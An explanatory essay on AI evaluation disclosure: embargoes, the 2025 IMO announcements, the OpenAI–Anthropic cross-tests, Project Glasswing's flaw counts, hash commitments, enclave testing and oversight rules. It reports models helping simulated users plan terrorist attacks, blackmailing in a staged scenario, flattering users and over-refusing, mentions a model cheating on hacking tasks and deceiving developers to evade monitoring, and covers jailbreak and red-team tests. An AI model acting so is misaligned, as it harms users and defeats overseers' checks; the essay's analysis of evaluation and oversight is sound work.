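According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the new structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more, and getting no good answer.

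According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the firings involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The public can't judge whether the company was right. Either way, an employee considering talking to Apollo now has reason to fear being fired, and would be safer with the private interviews METR proposed in October.

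## Whether embargoes hold, and what waiting costs

Agreements about shared tests also settle when results come out. An embargo asks each company to give up the publicity of being first and to trust its rivals to do the same. Suppose companies A and B have equally impressive results from the same contest, and the organizer asks both to wait a week. The points in this table are invented and stand for what each company gains from its announcement:

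| | B waits | B announces early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A announces early | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by announcing early, whether or not company B waits. A gets 5 points instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B has the same choice, so both announce early and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

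The organizer can change this by refusing to work with either company after a breach. If both expect one more contest, worth another 3 points to each, waiting brings 6 points in total and breaking the embargo brings 5. But the companies have to believe the threat. If they think the organizer will carry it out with probability p, a company that breaks the embargo expects 5 + 3(1 − p) points, which is less than 6 only if p is above two-thirds. MLCommons is in a strong position because it can bar companies from future rounds of MLPerf. An organizer has much less leverage over a company that never needed its help, or one that expects a rival to announce early anyway.

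### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. According to the newsletter The Sizzle, 2025 was the first year that AI companies were invited to try the same problems. The organizers wanted the companies to delay announcing their results to avoid overshadowing the students.

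*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organizers had asked companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold on 21 July. Creative Collaboration's reprint of the article (2025) adds that OpenAI's announcement prompted DeepMind to bring its own forward, while a third company, Harmonic, still planned to wait until the 28th.

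The two companies described the request differently, in statements that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his blog. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had waited. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. The LessWrong post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* contains a third version, from a friend of someone involved in the discussion, in which the request was to wait until a week after the closing ceremony.

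All three could be true. Brown said OpenAI's only contact with the IMO was with one organizer, whom it told about the announcement beforehand. The IMO may have sent the longer request to the companies it was working with, while that organizer asked OpenAI only to wait for the ceremony.

People also disagree about whether OpenAI waited even that long. Brown said OpenAI announced its result at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, after the closing ceremony. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also puts the announcement right after the ceremony and before the party, but an IMO coordinator said it came before the ceremony. According to the LessWrong post, a coordinator for the one problem that OpenAI's model failed to solve said the jury and coordinators generally found the company's behavior "rude and inappropriate".

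None of these accounts reports that OpenAI agreed to wait until 28 July, so it seems to have disregarded a request that others were following. It also had little to lose by announcing early, because it graded its own answers, while Olympiad coordinators graded and certified DeepMind's, as Edwards notes. The LessWrong post points out that OpenAI was also not among the companies cooperating with the IMO. DeepMind needed the organizers' permission to publish an official grade and got it a week before the 28th. The embargo therefore lasted two days after OpenAI's announcement for everyone except Harmonic.

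The public would have lost very little by waiting nine days, since nobody could use OpenAI's experimental model yet. DeepMind's result came two days after OpenAI's and had been graded independently, which made it well worth the wait for anyone who doubted that a company would mark its own proofs strictly.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

An embargo between OpenAI and Anthropic held that same summer. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August 2025. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

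Each company held unflattering findings about the other, so neither could publish early without risking that the other would do the same. The Olympiad's organizers had no similar leverage over OpenAI.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models for the other's tests. Much of Anthropic's work relied on a version of Claude that played the part of a user in about 1,250 long conversations for each set of scores. Another copy of Claude then graded the model's behavior. These are some of the main figures from Bowman and colleagues and from OpenAI (2025):

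| Test | Tester | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refusing requests in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of conversations | Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3: 9%; o4-mini: 1% | No comparable figure |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | o3: 100% | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: 100% |
| Refusing to answer in hallucination tests | OpenAI | Lower, but with more false answers | As much as 70% |

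The percentages leave out one of Anthropic's most worrying findings. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it, and in most cases the user only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 sometimes did the same but resisted more. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and in extreme cases models encouraged users who seemed delusional.

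Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also had to change the blackmail scenario to test o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates can't be compared with those of the other models. OpenAI had found some of its test prompts by attacking its own models. Claude did well on those but may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

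The findings that went against the tester's interest are the most convincing. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, even though its software put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI found that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

### What readers lost by waiting for the exchange

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the results came out, and Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.1 by then. People choosing a model for ChatGPT-style products in September were therefore reading results for the previous generation of models.

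The delay mattered most for the findings on misuse. Anthropic finished testing in early July, when GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still among OpenAI's main models. If it had published then, companies using those models would have had about a month to add safeguards before GPT-5 came out. By 27 August, many of them were deciding whether to switch, and they could not learn from the exchange whether GPT-5 had the same fault.

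The delay also gave both companies a chance to answer criticism with a newer model that the other had not tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1. Both claims may well be true, but they rest on each company's tests of its own model, which the exchange was supposed to supplement.

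The full headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* includes advice on what businesses should add to their GPT-5 evaluations. The advice is reasonable if it means checking GPT-5 for the same problems, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had found them in GPT-5.

Some of the seven weeks between testing and publication were useful, because a report in early July might have contained misunderstandings that the companies later cleared up with each other. But the finding about GPT-4.1 was simple enough to publish in preliminary form. The companies could have published a page of main findings and their limitations in July, and the full reports in August.

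Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organizing and each company knows its own models best. They thought publishing the tests would reach more people. It would also reduce the delay, since outsiders could run a public test on a new model the day it came out. However, developers could also train on the test.

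### Why software flaws stay secret

A long embargo is easier to defend when early publication could hurt people who had no part in the test. For example, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organizations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find security flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The first participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access.

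If Anthropic published a flaw at once, criminals could use it against everyone running the software. Security researchers therefore usually tell the people who maintain the software first, and give them a deadline so that they have a reason not to put off the repair indefinitely. Researchers conventionally publish after 90 days. If a repair comes sooner, they publish about 45 days after it, so that users have time to install it.

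Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45. It may share them sooner if a flaw is repaired, but would generally still withhold full technical details for 30 days after the repair. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for two more weeks.

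The argument for shorter deadlines is that secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. The security company VulnCheck cites a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. As more people get capable models, attackers will also find flaws independently. But volunteers who maintain free software may struggle to repair a serious flaw in 30 days, especially if they have dozens of others waiting. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

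### What Anthropic promised and reported

Anthropic promised at launch, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. It published its first report on 22 May, halfway to the deadline, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The update's main claim was that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Anthropic gave examples from a few partners, such as 271 flaws that Mozilla had fixed in one version of its Firefox browser, but did not say how many of the 10,000 had been checked.

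Anthropic gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had reported a higher figure in April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 85% to 93%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 62%. The first group may have included less serious flaws, which makes the comparison rough, or it may have contained unusually clear cases. A reader who applied the April rate to the model's serious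 findings in May would have expected about 5,500 real ones, while Anthropic projected nearly 3,900.

Even 3,900 may be too high. Anthropic got that figure by applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings, which works only if the reviewed ones were typical. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the unreviewed ones may be weaker.

### Epoch AI's review of the claims

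The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws a month with an old model, then spends ten times as much on a new one and finds 100. The monthly total has risen fivefold, but the company now finds half as many flaws per dollar. It can't tell from the total whether the new model is better.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, reports that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws among 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The main difficulty was explaining the rise. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so Epoch could not say how much of the rise came from better AI and how much from extra spending.

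One hard test suggested a smaller improvement. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

Epoch was more confident about the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

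Epoch also explained why some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several early scores came from an unfinished version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger, and the difference became clear after the UK institute tested it. Most outsiders couldn't have discovered this because they had no access to either version.

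Epoch AI therefore supported the claim about attacks, for which it had benchmark scores, and left open the claim about finding flaws. The 10,000 figure was evidence of a lot of repair work to do, but it did not show how much better the new model was.

### The slow pace of repairs

Anthropic put its running totals on a public dashboard, which it updates by replacing the old figures. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first totals to a security mailing list. They can be compared with the update of 2 November by Anthropic (2026):

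| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been repaired. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

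Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number in May. Most maintainers were still within their 90 days, some repaired flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. By November the first reason mostly no longer applied, because everything reported by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 repairs had been to those 1,596 flaws, more than 900 would have remained unrepaired. Some of those may have been duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

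In May, Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. Maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and the average presumably covers just those 75. If so, it will rise as maintainers finish the slower repairs. Early benchmark scores fall for the same reason when a model finishes the easy tasks first.

Outsiders have calculated the fix rate differently. In September, VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Only 2,298 of those findings had reached maintainers, who had fixed 9% of them. The 0.8% figure is low mainly because it takes people a long time to check and report what the AI finds.

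The number of flaws reported was provisional. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number reported to maintainers, fell between October and November because many of Anthropic's reports duplicated each other. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 flaws still counted as reported had gone directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

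### Publishing a hash before the finding

Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's objection by using a cryptographic hash function, which lets it commit to a finding without revealing it. The function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can quickly calculate the string, but nobody can work backward from the string to the document. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and finding a second document with the same string is practically impossible.

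An evaluator first writes up a finding and publishes only a hash of the document. Once the danger has passed, it publishes the document itself. Readers run the same hash function on the document and compare the result with the earlier hash. If the two match, the text has not changed since the evaluator published the hash.

On the day it launched Glasswing, Anthropic published hashes of several unrepaired flaws in an article by Carlini and colleagues, who promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic later added a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and the name of the software once the disclosure deadline has passed.

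A matching hash proves that Anthropic had described a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real, serious or new. If Anthropic had mistaken a harmless bug for a serious one in April, the hash would still match. VulnCheck found several entries in the ledger whose fixes seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaws.

Anthropic takes the ledger's dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An archived copy of the ledger is better evidence for a skeptic, because it shows that a hash existed by the date the copy was made.

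Someone could also abuse the method by publishing hashes of many guesses and later revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a hash and by marking any finding it withdraws. In September, VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or 9%. Readers can see this rate, but if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, they never learn what it was.

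Evaluators could use hashes for ordinary test results too, but they would need to add a long random string to each score before hashing it, and publish that string with the result. Otherwise, anyone could hash all 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one matched.

OpenAI could have used this method at the Olympiad by publishing a hash of its model's proofs on 19 July and the proofs themselves on the 28th. This would have proved that it had them before DeepMind's announcement. In the table of invented points, this would reduce but not remove the advantage of announcing early, because a company also wants headlines, and few journalists would write about a string of random-looking characters.

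### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

A hash can prove that nobody changed a result during an embargo, but not that the developer hadn't seen the questions beforehand. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to keep the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

Ordinarily, either the evaluator risks leaking its questions or the developer has to hand over a copy of an expensive model. In DeepMind's pilot, both sides first approved the code that would run in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. They then put the model and the questions into the enclave, where the model answered the questions. Each side could verify cryptographically that its material stayed private.

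The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test, had tried this kind of test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, but only on an old public model and public data.

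Evaluators still had to trust some of Google's equipment, because the enclaves ran on its cloud service. Google says contracts and a ban on logging had long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. The pilot adds technical protection, which matters most for tests that a government would never send to a company. The announcement gave no scores and referred readers to a technical report for the findings.

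Double-blind testing could also reduce the drawbacks of waiting. An evaluator whose questions have stayed secret can use them again on the next model. If Anthropic had been able to run a sealed set of misuse tests on GPT-5 in August 2025, it could have added a few current scores to its report on the older models, without giving OpenAI the questions to train on.

The method could also help with embargoed results. The enclave could produce a signed record of the score, with hashes of the questions and the model. After the embargo, readers could check that the published score matched the test's result, and DeepMind could show that it had released the model that was tested. Arena's voters had no such check on Llama 4. The evaluator and the developer would still have to agree to release the record, and a company with a bad score could refuse.

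## What developers have promised to outside overseers

A developer can keep a bad test score to itself more easily if it has promised nobody the information. Since 2024 the leading developers have taken on a series of commitments to regulators, governments and the public, some backed by law and some not. They differ in who receives the information, what it covers, when it is due, what the public sees and what a breach costs:

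| Commitment | Who receives it | What it covers | When it is due | What the public sees | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, model reports | The EU's AI Office | Test results, safeguards, reasons for release | By release, or up to 15 business days later | At most a summary | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| EU code, incident reports | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Harm, causes, response | First report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing automatically | Possible fines under the AI Act |
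| California's SB 53 | The public and a state emergency office | Safety policy, risk summaries, serious incidents | Model reports by release; incidents within 15 days | Published documents, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state | Safety policy, serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Safety policy | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
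| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | Whether internal controls work | No date for the auditor's findings | Nothing required | None |

The EU code gives an overseer the most evidence, and the state laws give the public the most.

### Model reports under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but the Act's duties are mandatory. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show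 that it complies in some other way.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company gives the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which rules out redactions for commercial secrecy, the reason Anthropic gave for many of its cuts to METR's November report.

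The report must include every test result that helps explain the model's most serious risks, along with the scoring and elicitation methods. The company also hands over at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random so that it can't pick flattering ones.

But five transcripts may be too few to reveal a problem. In the imaginary hacking test, the model cheated on 12 of 120 tasks. Five random transcripts would include at least one of those 12 about 42% of the time, and officials would need 26 for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, but it may not think to. The company must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, though it initially decides which ones do.

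The company also attaches any outside evaluators' reports to its own, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and describes the access and resources those evaluators had. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to justify that. The code says evaluators should keep control over publishing their own findings, but it is vaguer about what they should be allowed to examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

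A company that isn't ready to submit its full report can send an interim one and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. It also covers developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training technique. The test results, samples and outside reports can come later.

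For up to three weeks, customers may be using a model while the AI Office has the company's conclusion but not the evidence for it. This is nearly the opposite of what Cotra recommends, but it is better than an open-ended delay because the evidence is due by a deadline. The list of conditions also gives officials something to check. If a company writes that its argument fails once the model can run for a day without supervision, the AI Office can ask whether anyone has tried letting it run unsupervised for that long.

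Companies must revise a report when they have good reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or the discovery of a flaw in the tests. They also generally update reports on their most capable models every six months. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why. The AI Office gets this list, but the public may not, because the code asks companies to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

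### Incident reports in three stages

When something goes wrong, the first report comes long before anyone knows the whole story. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
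| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines seem to depend more on how fast the authorities need to act than on how bad the harm is. Developers have ten days to report a death but only two to report a failing power grid, probably because officials can still limit the damage to the grid.

After the first report, the company sends an intermediate one every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. If a company learns on 1 March that someone has copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, it must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March and an intermediate one by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

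Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes what the reports cover, including the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective action and the root cause. Companies provide these details to the best of their knowledge, so in its first report on the theft, the company might state only that a large file left the network on a certain night and that it has cut off two accounts. It would also include any advice for the authorities, but could explain later how the thief got in.

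For some incidents, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. Many first reports will therefore be partly wrong, and some will be false alarms. These errors do limited damage because the reports are confidential. According to the code's text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office handles reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office can question the company, alert national authorities or ask another developer whether it has seen the same attack. If the suspicion proves mistaken, the company can correct it in the next report without a public retraction.

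This works only if officials know whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The act legal article says one would expect the reporting template to have a clear field for marking this, which suggests that it lacks one. An official reading an unlabeled initial report could mistake a guess about the cause for a finding.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to read the reports it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to track the latest developments. They expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but each model report could contain hundreds of pages of results. A first incident report is also useful only if someone acts on it the week it arrives.

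### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but don't have to publish them.

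A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the redacted text for five years. A public note such as "we removed two paragraphs on how our monitoring detects theft, because thieves could use them" would presumably be a sufficient explanation.

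SB 53 requires developers to provide part of a redaction statement, but not the most useful part, which is whether their conclusions depend on what they removed. The rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, which METR published itself.

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

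California's definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the developer in the March example would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days but might never have to report it to California's office. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

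New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that does business in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, and has little reason to report to California any later.

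Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Incident rules involve the state only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed, but an auditor might find a broken monitoring system that the company believed was working.

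A $1 million fine for a single violation in California is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer above the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million there.

California's SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework binding. If a developer writes that it will test every model for biological risks before release and then releases one untested, the state's attorney general can sue. The company may weaken the framework instead, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules may tempt lawyers to write vague frameworks, but they also prevent a company from dropping a specific promise unnoticed.

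### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short statement of principles with no legal weight. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that "morally binding" was Trump's phrase. According to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the statement suggests that companies "should" adopt its four layers of control.

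The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clauses. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, and give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works. It is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the monitoring too. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

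Under the accord, the auditor's report does not go to the government or the public, so the findings stay inside the company. A board committee can be useful, since directors can overrule a chief executive who ignores a warning, but it is not an outside overseer.

The accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company designs its monitoring to check only half of what its AI agents do, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended.

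The accord also doesn't settle who counts as independent. NPR reports that in mid-September Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. Neither firm's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators may be rigorous, but a bank's auditor would have to explain a similar arrangement.

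The accord at first had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

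The wording is softer for the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House saying that the companies "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have only a month before then, so the committee could hardly consider a thorough audit at its first meeting.

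The dates still help, because on 1 January a journalist can ask all six companies whether they have hired an auditor and who it is. A company that won't answer will look worse than it would have in October, when it could say the work was under way.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, made a wider promise in November, when they joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, nor had the American and Chinese governments, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

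### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a permanent body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would turn promises like these into common rules. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The most detailed accounts of the body date from late September, before it had launched, and its target date was still ahead in early December.

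The idea goes back at least to July, when Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most advanced models before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

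Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which polices American brokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. The September plan still envisioned industry funding but no longer included the government. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, says a version with government backing stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first.

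Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, define what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice and support outside organizations that test models before release. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also run tests itself, because some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough.

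The published plans contain no rule on releasing results. They mention guidelines for reporting incidents, but not whether the public would see the reports. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Membership is also undecided, and according to the Chinese account, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

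SAFA's power to approve auditors could matter more than any tests it runs. If the accord's signers hire only SAFA-approved auditors, three of those signers will have helped decide who may audit them. The working group reportedly considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Her experience would be valuable, but METR would then depend on the companies for access to their models while advising the body that certifies its competitors.

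### Whether promises change what companies do

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for evaluating severe risks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and no company scored above a B-minus.

The test was strict, since a company failed if it missed one component, and the Midas Project campaigns for tighter rules. But the result may also overstate the promise's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies of this kind before the summit, and some of the companies that did well might have done so without the promise. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on another outside review, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away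 from some safety protocols.

The Belfer Center's study found few public responses from companies to serious findings and little action by governments. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings and classed 211 as possible safety hazards in a model or developer they could identify. They report that 40 of the 211 had some effect on policy, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

These numbers come from a period when companies were obliged to respond to hardly anyone. The study ends in August 2026, and SB 53 was in force for only the last eight months. The study can't show whether binding duties work better, because there were too few to compare.

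The newer commitments might not improve the numbers much either. The study counted only fixes that a company had publicly linked to a finding, and none of the commitments in the table clearly requires that. The EU code comes closest by requiring a company to explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to release a model, but the explanation goes to the AI Office. A company could therefore fix every fault and report each fix to the office without the fixes counting in the study.

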